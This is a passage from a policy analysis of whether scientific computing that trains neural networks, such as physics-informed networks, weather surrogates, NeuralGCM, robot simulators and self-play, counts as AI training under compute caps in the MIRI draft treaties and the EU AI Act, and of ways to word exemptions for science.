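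A reusable network saves computing time only if it handles enough cases to make up for its training. *Newton-PINet* (2026) compares several methods on a one-dimensional problem in which a substance spreads and reacts. Reusable networks took 3.5 to 11 hours to train and then under a second for each new case. An ordinary PINN, which needs a new training run each time, took 369 seconds per case. The quickest networks to train therefore saved time overall after about 34 cases, and the slowest after about 107. Accuracy varied widely. Two DeepONets, a type of neural operator, each trained in 3.5 hours and had relative squared errors of 0.41 and 0.08, while another network took an hour longer and reached 0.0003. Even 11 hours on an H100 at full FP32 speed is at most 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

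An ordinary PINN is also a weak baseline because it is slow, and weak baselines are common in this field. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning had beaten a standard solver on fluid problems, and found that 60 of them made comparisons that were unfair to the solver. Some compared a fast, rough network with a slow, highly accurate simulation, although the simulation could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver. When they re-ran ten of the comparisons with better solvers, the solver won seven. They left PINNs out of the review because they considered the question of PINN speed settled.

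Zhao and colleagues report that their operator is 30 to 40 times faster than a conventional simulation on the same grid. McGreivy and Hakim's standard would compare the two at equal accuracy instead. A conventional simulation on a coarser grid might be as accurate as the network, so the true advantage could be smaller. These speed comparisons also leave out the computation used to generate the training data, which a surrogate must offset before it saves any overall.

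The networks described so far are narrow, but researchers have also begun training single models on simulations of many kinds of physics, so that one network can handle both air and magnetised gas, for example. Such models need more parameters and more data, and they could reach the lower caps without unusual hardware. For example, thirty-two A100 chips can perform up to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in four weeks.

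Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the data needed to train a physics model of the same type. Such a model can treat a small block of the simulated space as a token. With blocks of 10 × 10 × 10 cells, one snapshot of a grid with a billion cells gives a million tokens. A network with a billion parameters would reach 10^22 FLOP after processing about 1.7 million snapshots, which take up about 27 million gigabytes at four FP32 numbers per cell. This is a lot of data, but less than the roughly 100 million gigabytes that Frontier-E wrote just so that it could restart after interruptions. Training could also reach the same total with fewer snapshots by going through them several times.

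Reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times as much computation, for example by training a network with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. The European Commission has already used 10^24 in an example of a model of weather or other physical systems that falls outside its rules for general-purpose AI.

### A network inside a weather code

Many simulation codes keep most of their physics and replace only one part with a neural network. The grid cells of a global weather model are usually kilometres wide, too coarse to show individual clouds, so the code estimates the effect of clouds from the average temperature, humidity and wind in a cell. Detailed formulas for this are slow, so a team can run them, or a much finer simulation, on many sample conditions and train a small network to reproduce the results. The weather code then calls the network instead of the formulas.

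Training such a component takes little compute. By the six-operations rule, a network with a million parameters trained on 10 billion examples would need about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 1/170,000 of 10^22. Once trained, the network runs in every cell or column at every time step, so over a long climate simulation it may do far more arithmetic than its training took. That arithmetic is ordinary inference, though, because the weights stay fixed.

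### How the five marks sort these methods

The table applies the five marks of training (optimisation, a flexible model, outside data, reuse and generality) to each method.

| Method | Optimisation | Flexible model | Outside data | Reuse | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINN for one flow | Yes | Yes | Only if measurements are added | No | No |
| PINN with design properties as inputs | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Within the chosen range | No |
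| Neural quantum state for one molecule | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Orbformer | Yes | Yes | Structures, but no answers | Yes | No |
| Surrogate or neural operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless trained on equations alone | Yes | No |
| Multi-physics model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Learned cloud component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row in the table meets the first two criteria, so a definition based on neural networks and optimisation would count all of this work as AI training. A test based on outside data gives inconsistent results, because it separates two neural operators that do the same job if one learned from simulations and the other from equations.

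Reuse is a better test, because a definition that requires both a flexible model and reuse excludes a physics-informed neural network (PINN) trained for one flow and a neural quantum state trained for one molecule. This fits the reason for capping training, since copying the PINN's weights spreads only the solution for one flow around one wing.

Whether a trained network can be reused depends on small design choices. Adding wing thickness as an input turns a network that solves the flow around one wing into a model that works for many, with nearly the same program and hardware. Surrogates and learned components are reusable by design, so a law would need some other reason to exempt them from a compute cap. The obvious reason is that they are narrow, but multi-physics models make narrowness a matter of degree. Even a model that predicts a hundred kinds of flow can't write text, but someone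 would still have to decide how many kinds of physics a model can cover before it counts as broad.

Whether these networks count as AI training or scientific computing makes little practical difference today because they use so few operations. Even the upper bound for the turbulence PINN is 7,000 times below a ban at 10^24 operations. The approval requirement at 10^22 could affect multi-physics models and neural quantum states for molecules slightly larger than caffeine.

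### The EU's exclusion for learned physics components

The EU AI Act regulates "AI systems" separately from general-purpose models. It defines an AI system, in part, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) place a weather code with a learned cloud component outside this definition, though it might seem to qualify.

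Paragraph 41 excludes systems that can infer only "in a narrow manner" because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. Paragraph 42 applies this reasoning to systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. Under paragraph 42, these systems do infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing", and their many years of use are one sign of this.

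Paragraph 43 gives the example of machine learning that approximates "complex atmospheric processes, such as cloud microphysics or turbulence" to make forecasts faster. It also covers machine learning that estimates parameters for an established physics model, which would include a weather centre adjusting its cloud constants this way. Paragraph 45 gives a further reason, which is that any self-adjustment in these systems improves computational performance and doesn't change how they make decisions.

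The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation, published its objections on 7 February 2025, within days of the guidelines' first release. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) cites Recital 12, an explanatory passage of the Act, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL argues that any one of the three is enough, so a system can't have the capacity to infer and still be basic data processing. It calls the years-in-use test "bizarre", because a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers. It also rejects paragraph 49, which excludes systems because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. It maintains that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, remains in scope when used to make decisions about people.

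ICCL's main argument applies even more strongly to the cloud example, which ICCL does not discuss. A cloud network learns from examples, and the guidelines list supervised learning and deep learning among the techniques that make a system AI. The years-in-use test doesn't support the Commission's position either, since neural networks for clouds are much newer than logistic regression. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, similarly found no obvious logic behind which examples counted as AI and which did not. When the Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, it kept the passages that ICCL had quoted.

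The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. A network that estimates cloud effects for a weather code doesn't make decisions about anyone, and most AI systems have no duties under the Act anyway, according to the guidelines. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means. The guidelines don't cover general-purpose models, so they don't affect the thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

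The exclusion in paragraph 43 fits the four kinds of network unevenly. It clearly covers the learned component. It less clearly covers a surrogate that replaces the whole simulation, because no established physics model remains for the surrogate to assist. The exclusion is based on improving computational performance, which a PINN does not do if it runs slower than an ordinary solver. A compute cap that copied this wording would exempt learned cloud components, whose training is far too small to reach any cap, and leave it unclear whether the larger runs are exempt.

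## Which operations count when simulation and learning are combined

If a job includes some AI training, a compute cap needs a rule for the job's other operations. In an invented example, an engineering group simulates the air flow around 10,000 wing shapes, using 10^20 FLOP for each and 10^24 in total. It saves the results and trains a surrogate model on them with 10^21 more. At Frontier-E's early speed, the simulations would occupy all of Frontier for nearly four weeks, while a single H100 at full FP16 speed could do the training in 12 days.

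If only the training counts, the group's total is 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, so it doesn't have to report the project. If everything counts, the total is 1.001 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the level at which the draft's ban begins. The simulations alone would have been legal, but adding the training, about a thousandth of the work, would make the whole project illegal.

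Scientists and engineers combine simulation with learning in several ways, and the right rule for counting operations depends partly on how closely the simulation is tied to the network's weights.

### Simulating first and training afterwards

In the wing example, the simulations finish before training starts, so they don't depend on the network. An engineer could use the same files to train a different network or to answer a question without one. The simulations still improve the surrogate, because a network trained on 10,000 wings will usually make better predictions about a new wing than one trained on 100.

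*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has no rule for operations spent on generating data. Its definition of a training run excludes plain simulation, so the natural reading is that only the 10^21 training operations count. However, the draft lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", so MIRI saw it as part of AI development.

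### Training through the physics code

A differentiable simulator can calculate how its result would change if any number inside it changed slightly, as adjoint models in weather forecasting do. A neural network inside the simulation can therefore learn from the final result.

NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model that Google researchers and their partners published in 2024, combines a conventional solver with a neural network. The solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air, and the network adds the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid. During training, the program runs the combined model forward from past weather, compares the forecast with the ERA5 weather record, and sends the error back through both the network and the solver. The team lengthened the training forecasts from six hours to five days, so by the end each update to the weights required simulating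 up to five days of weather and then calculating backwards through that simulation.

A toy version shows why the physics can't be separated from the learning. Suppose the physics shrinks a temperature difference x to 90% of its value at each step, and a "network" with a single weight w adds a correction:

x_new = 0.9 · x + w

Starting from x = 10 with w = 0, two steps give 8.1. The measured value is 10, so the squared error is 3.61. Each unit of w adds 1 to the result through the second step and 0.9 through the first, because the physics in the second step multiplies the first step's contribution by 0.9. The total change is 1.9 per unit of w, so the gradient is 2 × (8.1 − 10) × 1.9 = −7.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 0.722, and the two steps now give 9.47.

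The 0.9 in that gradient is a derivative of the physics. Without it, a program would get −3.8 and correct the weight by too little. In a real model, the solver's forward and backward operations contribute to every weight update in the same way, so a rule that counts the operations behind weight updates must include them.

### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Engineers often train robots like this in simulation, where a fall costs nothing. The network reads the robot's joint angles and chooses how hard each motor should push. The physics code calculates where the legs will be a few milliseconds later, and the program gives a reward for moving forward. After many such steps, it updates each weight by

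w_new = w + η · average of (R − b) · ∂ log p / ∂w

Here p is the probability the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and b is the reward normally expected. The sign is positive because the aim is to raise the reward.

No gradient passes through the physics, unlike in NeuralGCM. The physics enters the formula only through the rewards and the situations the robot gets into. The program still needs fresh simulation for each batch, because the robot behaves differently after each update. The simulator can easily do most of the arithmetic, especially if it also renders the robot's camera images.

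Few robot training runs come near a cap today. One H100 running at full FP32 speed for a day performs at most 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10^22, and training a simple walking controller takes less than that.

Game-playing programs can use far more computation to generate data than to learn from it. Erben and colleagues examine AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so the program used about 540 operations to generate data for every operation it used to learn. If a run with the same split used 10^24 FLOP in total, learning would account for about 1.8 × 10^21, which is below MIRI's reporting threshold.

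The MIRI draft explicitly includes reinforcement learning and self-play in its definition of a training run. In AlphaGo Zero, nearly all the search operations go to running the neural network, because the rules of Go take hardly any computation to apply. A robot simulator is harder to classify, since most of its operations may be ordinary physics calculations. The draft covers "any computational process" that optimises the parameters, and the most natural reading includes the physics.

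### When the model chooses the next simulation

The wing group could save computing time through active learning, in which the surrogate helps choose which wings to simulate. The group might simulate 8,000 shapes of its own choosing and train several copies of the surrogate on them. If the copies' predictions for a new shape differ, the surrogate is evidently unreliable for that shape. The program simulates such shapes next, retrains the copies and repeats the cycle until it has done another 2,000 simulations.

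Those 2,000 simulations use 2 × 10^23 FLOP. They resemble the robot's practice in that the group would not have run exactly the same ones without the network. But the physics of each wing is the same whoever picked it, and anyone who wants to train a surrogate later can still use the results. By contrast, a recording of an untrained robot falling over is much less useful to a robot that can already walk.

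### What the European Commission counts

The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For the 10^23 FLOP indicator, which helps identify general-purpose models, it means compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk threshold, it has the broader meaning of cumulative compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in that cumulative figure, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

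If a model learns from synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated the data, including passes for data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the passes for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10.

The provider need not count:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
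- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research, including failed experiments in generating data
- the training of a parent model whose knowledge passes to a smaller one (distillation)
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning
- the recomputation of a network's intermediate values to save memory

The last exclusion could matter for models like NeuralGCM. The backward pass needs the intermediate states of the whole forecast, and programs often store only some of them and recalculate the rest. The Commission's wording refers to "activations", the values inside a neural network, so it is unclear whether recalculating the state of the atmosphere would be excluded.

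The annex never mentions the output of physics simulations. The specific rule on synthetic data refers to forward passes, which a conventional solver doesn't have, so on that reading the wing simulations don't count. The general rule suggests that they do, since they clearly contributed to what the surrogate can do, and engineers commonly call simulated data synthetic. Distillation offers some support for counting them. A surrogate learns from a simulation much as a small model learns from a large one, and the Commission counts the compute used to run the large model to produce private data, but not the compute used to train it.

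Whether the simulations count makes no practical difference for the wing surrogate, because a model that predicts only air flow is not general-purpose. It could matter for a general-purpose model that learns partly from simulations, such as a video model trained on simulated scenes. Suppose a provider uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train such a model and 10^24 FLOP on private simulations. If the simulations count, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

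Even then, enforcement would be difficult. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and leaving out the simulations changes the total by only about 10%. The margin exists because exact figures are hard to obtain, so it doesn't entitle a provider to omit operations that count. But a regulator who sees only the final figure could hardly tell an omission from an imprecise estimate.

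The exemption for public data is convenient for scientists, who often publish their simulations anyway. If the wing group put its archive online, it could count only the 10^21 operations. The Commission exempts such data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for web text, but simulation archives usually record the code that produced them, and often the machine it ran on.

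### Estimating the total

Erben and colleagues describe two methods of estimating training compute, and the Commission lets providers use a version of either. The hardware-based method estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran. The other method, which the Commission calls architecture-based and Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, estimates it from the model's design, usually with the six-operations formula for language models.

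For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods gave figures that differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates works for language models because both methods estimate the same quantity. With a differentiable simulator, the methods estimate different quantities. The hardware-based method counts the physics calculations because they run on the same chips, but the six-operations formula leaves them out because the equations have no trainable parameters. If the hardware figure is 10^23 and the formula gives 10^21, the geometric mean is 10^22, which measures neither the whole job nor the network's part of it. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which would give about 2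 × 10^21.

Erben and colleagues say that a large gap between the two figures calls for a closer look and perhaps a more detailed calculation. For combined jobs, that is better advice than averaging. The Commission's general formula already allows a more detailed calculation. It multiplies the number of passes by the operations in a full pass, and a provider could include the solver's operations in each pass. The shortcut of six operations per parameter is meant only for certain large language models.

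The hardware-based method can't separate the simulator from the network when both run on the same chip, because utilisation figures don't distinguish between programs running at the same time. A developer who wanted to count only part of the work would have to put that part on separate chips, which could slow the job by adding communication between them. Robot training often keeps the simulator and the network on one chip to avoid that delay. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques.

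Mixing number formats makes the estimate less accurate. When programs on a chip use different formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the chip's peak speed in the smallest format, accepting that this may overstate the total. The error is modest for language models, but on an H100 that runs FP64 physics alongside FP8 training, this method would count the physics at 58 times the chip's peak FP64 speed.

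### Counting everything

Counting every operation is simple because the owner of a machine can report the whole job without deciding which part was learning. It also means that a developer gains nothing by moving work from training into data preparation.

Good data can replace some training. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after further training on high-quality synthetic data, which used only about 2% as much compute as the original training. A cap that doesn't count the compute used to make such data leaves out part of what produced the improvement.

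If the rule counts the operations behind an old simulation archive whenever someone trains on it, every user's total includes all of them. Fifty groups that each trained a small network on the wing archive would all break the 10^24 ban, although the simulations ran only once. A student who trained a small network on the output of Frontier-E, which used perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone who trained on ERA5 would first have to work out how many operations ECMWF used to reconstruct decades of weather.

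Drafters could avoid this by counting only fresh simulations, but then a network trained on last year's archive could be legal while an identical network, trained on identical data simulated this year, would be banned. Groups would have a reason to run their simulations first, for some other stated purpose, and train on them later.

Counting the simulation as well as the training also fits poorly with how MIRI chose its figures. In the notes to its draft, MIRI explains the 10^24 ban by comparison with models such as DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure covers training but not generating the training data. Adding 10^24 operations of fluid dynamics to the 10^21 used to train a wing surrogate gives a total of similar size for a network that can only predict air flow.

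Counting every operation in simulations that finish before training starts mostly harms science and does little to prevent dangerous AI. The case for counting everything is much stronger for self-play. If only learning counted, a program with AlphaGo Zero's split between generating games and learning from them could have more than 99% of its operations left out. A rule based on the ratio of data operations to learning operations could not separate the wing surrogate from the Go program, because both use several hundred or more operations on data for each one on learning.

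### Rules in between

One compromise counts the operations used to update weights and those AI models use to generate data, so it includes the Go program's search but not the wing simulations. It resembles the Commission's rule on forward passes. The distinction makes sense because a capable language model can pass on its abilities through the text it writes, while a model trained on a flow solver's output can learn only how air behaves.

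Erben and colleagues would leave even AI-generated data out of the count if other developers could reuse it. They argue that nobody can reliably tell which model produced a dataset, that the number of rejected samples varies too much for a consistent count, and that a company that makes its own data should not be treated worse than one that buys it. The first two arguments are weaker for physics simulations, whose owners usually know which code they ran and for how long. The third applies fully, because if simulation counted, a ban would apply to the group that made the wing archive but not to a group that bought it.

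The compromise leaves out too much in other cases. It excludes most of the operations in a robot simulator because an AI model does not perform them, although the network could not learn without them. It is also unclear how the compromise applies when a hybrid such as NeuralGCM generates the data, since part of each forecast comes from a network and part from conventional physics.

Erben and colleagues instead propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This test includes self-play, robot simulators and the physics inside NeuralGCM, but excludes the wing simulations that the group chose in advance.

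Active learning is hard to classify. Erben and colleagues count it, so the 2,000 simulations that the surrogate chose would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP. But they justify the test by saying that such data can't easily be reused to train other models, and the data from simulated wings can be. Applied strictly, the test would penalise the group for choosing its simulations more efficiently, and the group could avoid this by having an engineer pick the shapes from a list.

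The table applies the four rules to invented jobs. The self-play row uses AlphaGo Zero's split.

| Job | Weight updates by the network alone | Plus data generated by AI models | Plus anything that depends on the current weights | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, all simulations chosen in advance | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Surrogate that chose a fifth of its simulations | 10^21 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
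| Weather model trained through its solver, or robot trained in a simulator: 10^23 in total, 10^21 in the network | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Self-play program | 1.8 × 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The third rule is the best starting point, but it needs a second condition. Operations that generate data should count if the data depends on the current weights and loses most of its value once those weights change. Erben and colleagues already apply the second condition to AlphaGo Zero, whose board positions they expect to be of little use for training a different model. This condition would exclude the simulations chosen using the surrogate, so both wing surrogates would count as 10^21 operations. The robot simulator would still count in full, as would the solver inside the weather model, whose operations go directly into the weight updates.

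For a general-purpose model, the changed rule should also count the operations used to generate private data in advance with another AI model. It would otherwise miss them, because such data stays useful and doesn't depend on the new model's weights. Erben and colleagues would object that this is hard to audit, and they are probably right, but leaving these operations out would let a developer do much of the work of training in a separate, uncounted job.

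These rules would count some harmless work. A car company that trained a driving system in a detailed simulator could pass 10^22 or even 10^24 FLOP mostly through physics and graphics. The MIRI draft lets its technical body approve exceptions for activities it considers safe, even for runs above the ban threshold, and gives self-driving vehicles as an example. The draft's examples don't include scientific models, so a weather centre that trained a much larger successor to NeuralGCM would have to ask for an exception.

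## Ways to write the exclusion, and the gaps each leaves

A drafter who wants to keep a compute cap from restricting science can define training narrowly, or define it broadly and exempt some training based on its purpose, the model's abilities, the machine, or an official's decision about the run. Each of these rules stops some harmless work or lets some risky training through. The comparison below assumes MIRI's thresholds, under which training needs approval above 10^22 FLOP and is banned above 10^24 FLOP.

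### Defining training narrowly

The simplest exclusion is a definition that simulation never meets:

> "Training run" means a computation that adjusts the parameters of a neural network to produce a model that people can use on new problems.

Cosmology simulations, 4D-Var weather analyses and searches for better wing shapes fall outside the definition because none adjusts a neural network. The closing words also exclude a PINN that solves one flow. If they were "a model that can answer new inputs", the definition would cover the PINN, because a position in the flow is also an input.

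Under this definition, physicists don't have to apply for anything or explain their motives. But it doesn't exempt a weather centre that trains a neural forecasting model or an engineering group that trains a surrogate model, because both produce reusable networks.

It also lets some AI through. MIRI's notes raise concerns about AI that doesn't use neural networks, and the requirement for new problems leaves another gap. Someone could train a large network only to find one toxic molecule, or one way into one computer system, and truthfully say that nobody will use it again. Exempting one-off networks is safe when the answer describes air flow, but not when the answer itself is dangerous. An owner could also claim to be solving a single problem, then keep the weights because they turn out to be useful elsewhere. The law could require the owner to delete the weights after the run. A PINN user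 would lose little, since the saved flow field contains the answer.

### Exempting research by its purpose

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A compute cap could borrow the idea:

> The cap does not apply to a model that its developer trains and uses solely for scientific research.

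The research exclusion suits the AI Act, which mostly regulates products. A model that stays in the laboratory reaches no customers, and the Act's duties can begin if the developer later sells it. But supporters of a compute cap worry that a model may be dangerous as soon as it exists. MIRI's drafters want to prevent superintelligence even if someone builds it by accident, and a research project could accidentally build it as easily as a commercial one.

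Research on AI is also scientific research, so under this clause a laboratory could train the largest language model in the world to study how language models scale. Adding "other than research on AI" would close that gap, but it would leave unclear whether the exclusion covers a team that designs a better neural network for weather forecasting, which is both AI research and atmospheric science.

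The word "solely" causes the opposite problem. A national weather service issues forecasts to the public, so its model serves more than research. Projects in the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that combines AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers, often have mixed purposes. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes one in which Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that hopes to sell fusion power, will model its demonstration device with a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real machine. Any trained network in the twin would serve both research and a future product.

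An exemption for "scientific" computing could also cover government weapons work. According to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, the programme's challenges now include speeding up the design of weapons components. Officials could call that research, but most supporters of a science exemption probably don't have it in mind.

Purposes are also hard to check, because the main evidence is documents the developer wrote. A purpose can change after training, when it is too late for a cap to limit the operations used.

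### Exempting models by ability

The European Commission's approach to general-purpose models, which looks at what a model produces and how many tasks it can do, suggests a third wording:

> The cap does not apply to a model that can perform only a narrow set of tasks and cannot generate language, or images or video from text.

This exclusion exempts a weather model whether a university, a government or a company owns it. An inspector can also check whether a model qualifies before training starts, by finding the output format in the program and looking at the training data. A network trained only on flow fields cannot learn English.

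Some narrow models, including biological ones, could be dangerous. One of the new Genesis projects, at the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for research on crops and microbes. That aim isn't alarming, but an exemption for narrow models would also cover a network that helps someone alter a virus. A test based on output type also misses some broad models. A network that operates a robot or moves a cursor on a screen may handle many tasks without producing text or pictures.

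A model's abilities can also change after the exempt run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A developer could train a network on a wide range of video, claim the exemption because the network produces no language, and then fine-tune it to write. Nobody knows how well that would work at a given scale. A network trained only on air flow would be a useless starting point, but one trained on most of the world's video might be a good one.

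The wording also denies the exemption to some harmless work, such as a weather model that writes its forecasts in prose or a materials tool that draws an alloy's microstructure from a written description. Developers could keep the exemption by leaving out these convenience features or putting them in a separate program.

### Exempting named machines

A list of exempt computers would be the easiest exclusion to apply:

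> The cap does not apply to computations on the public research computers listed in Annex A.

The list leaves a gap because the computers on it train AI as well as run physics simulations. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge tested the training of language models with 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion parameters on Frontier. The largest test used 3,072 graphics processors, about 8% of the machine. These were short speed tests, and the team didn't train the models to completion.

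Swiss researchers did complete a large model, Apertus, on Alps, the supercomputer on which Ltaief and colleagues ran their genome statistics. The larger version, released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the level of MIRI's ban. National laboratories also run finished commercial models. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory would run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Running a finished model is inference, which a training cap doesn't limit, but it puts commercial AI on a machine that a list of science computers would probably include.

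The Genesis Mission makes this mixing official policy. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and according to the Department of Energy (2025), it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. A year later, the programme had 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a single system that gives researchers access to advanced AI models, high-performance computing and software agents for simulation.

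AMD and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built the programme's first new supercomputer, Lux. It entered the TOP500 ranking in November 2026, according to the laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gives 2028 for its larger companion, Discovery. Two more systems, Solstice and Equinox, will go to Argonne National Laboratory, whose *Genesis Mission* still described both as in early development in mid-2026. Further funding was uncertain in late November 2026, when FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that Congress had not yet passed the programme's 2027 budget.

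Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes Lux as a machine for both kinds of work, with a peak speed of 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8 "for AI training" and 0.317 exaFLOP/s in FP64 for modelling and simulation. At those speeds, Lux would take 14 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP in training and 36 days in simulation.

Lux is also open to private users. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reserves half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission and the other half for paid use by public and private partners, whose projects can be proprietary. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing. Spread over Lux's 500 or so nodes, the paid half comes to about 3,500 hours a year on the whole machine. At 40% of peak speed in FP8, that is enough for 10^26 FLOP. An annex that named Lux would therefore give its paying customers enough uncapped time on it each year to train a model at California's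 frontier threshold.

The Argonne machines would widen the gap. Argonne National Laboratory says Solstice will have 100,000 NVIDIA chips, which are newer and faster than H100s. The same number of H100s would come within about 1% of the cluster threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck told GovCIO Media & Research that the company was bringing Argonne the same hardware and software that the major AI laboratories use. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US warhead laboratories, will focus on classified AI development.

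A list also leaves out many scientists. A chemist on a university cluster or a weather service that rents cloud computers would get no exemption for a program that Oak Ridge could run freely. Governments would negotiate to put their own machines on the list, and China would have little reason to accept a classified American computer on it.

The draft treaties avoid naming exempt machines. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the treaty's agency can apply less invasive checks to sensitive sites such as military data centres, but must still make sure that nobody uses them for dangerous AI. The draft also asks countries to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated hardware. Its precedent is START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. Physical separation works for missiles and space rockets, but Frontier and Lux use the same chips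 for AI training and scientific computing.

### Deciding case by case

An official could instead judge each run:

> A training run above 10^22 FLOP may start once the technical body has judged it safe and approved its methods.

Both of MIRI's drafts contain such a system. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, a developer reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the treaty's agency, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, though countries can appeal against excessive delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires inspectors from the United States and China to be at the training site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse.

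Both drafts also allow carve-outs, which are standing exceptions for activities that the agency's Director-General considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can permit runs above 10^24 under supervision, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs below that level. The If Anyone Builds It version requires two-thirds of the treaty's 15-member Executive Council to vote for a carve-out. In the other version, the technical body grants carve-outs, and either the United States or China can veto them.

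Either draft could easily include a carve-out for weather or fusion models, but someone would have to define those models, which would raise the same questions as an exemption by purpose or ability. Without a definition, the outcome depends on the Director-General's judgement and on relations between Washington and Beijing. Approval can also fail if the agency gets too many applications. Lux can reach 10^22 FLOP in about 20 minutes at 40% of its peak speed, so in theory it could complete 20,000 such runs a year. An agency with that many applications would have to delay them or approve most of them unread, and under the 30-day rule, missing a deadline would mean approving the run by default.

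Secrecy is a problem too. The draft agreement protects classified data from copying and disclosure. But a warhead laboratory that trained a surrogate model on its own simulations would still have to show those simulations to an international body, and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run. The If Anyone Builds It version is easier to accept, because its agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

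The draft agreement's whitelist of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP makes things harder for science. Scientific networks often have unusual designs, such as the determinants in neural quantum states or the physical equations in a PINN's loss, and each of these would need a place on the list. The list would surely include the transformer, the standard design for language models, so it would not distinguish a language model from a weather model that is also a transformer. MIRI wants the list in order to stop researchers from finding more efficient ways to train AI, and it is better suited to that purpose than to separating AI from science.

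### Whether operation counts track risk

All five options start with an operation count and then correct it. Some critics think the count itself is a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

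Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on Hooker's essay, argues that compute doesn't determine capability, because cleaner data, better designs and further training after the main run can all improve a model without much more compute. It also argues that capability doesn't determine risk, which also depends on how people use the model and what safeguards it has. Cohere's evidence includes Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters that performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in how regulators treat them, but such comparisons are easy to verify.

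The Falcon example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameter counts, which differ by a factor of 22, while training compute differs by a factor of about five. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations rule, that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The example still supports Cohere's point, since MIRI's draft would ban Falcon, the worse model, and could allow Llama 3, the better one.

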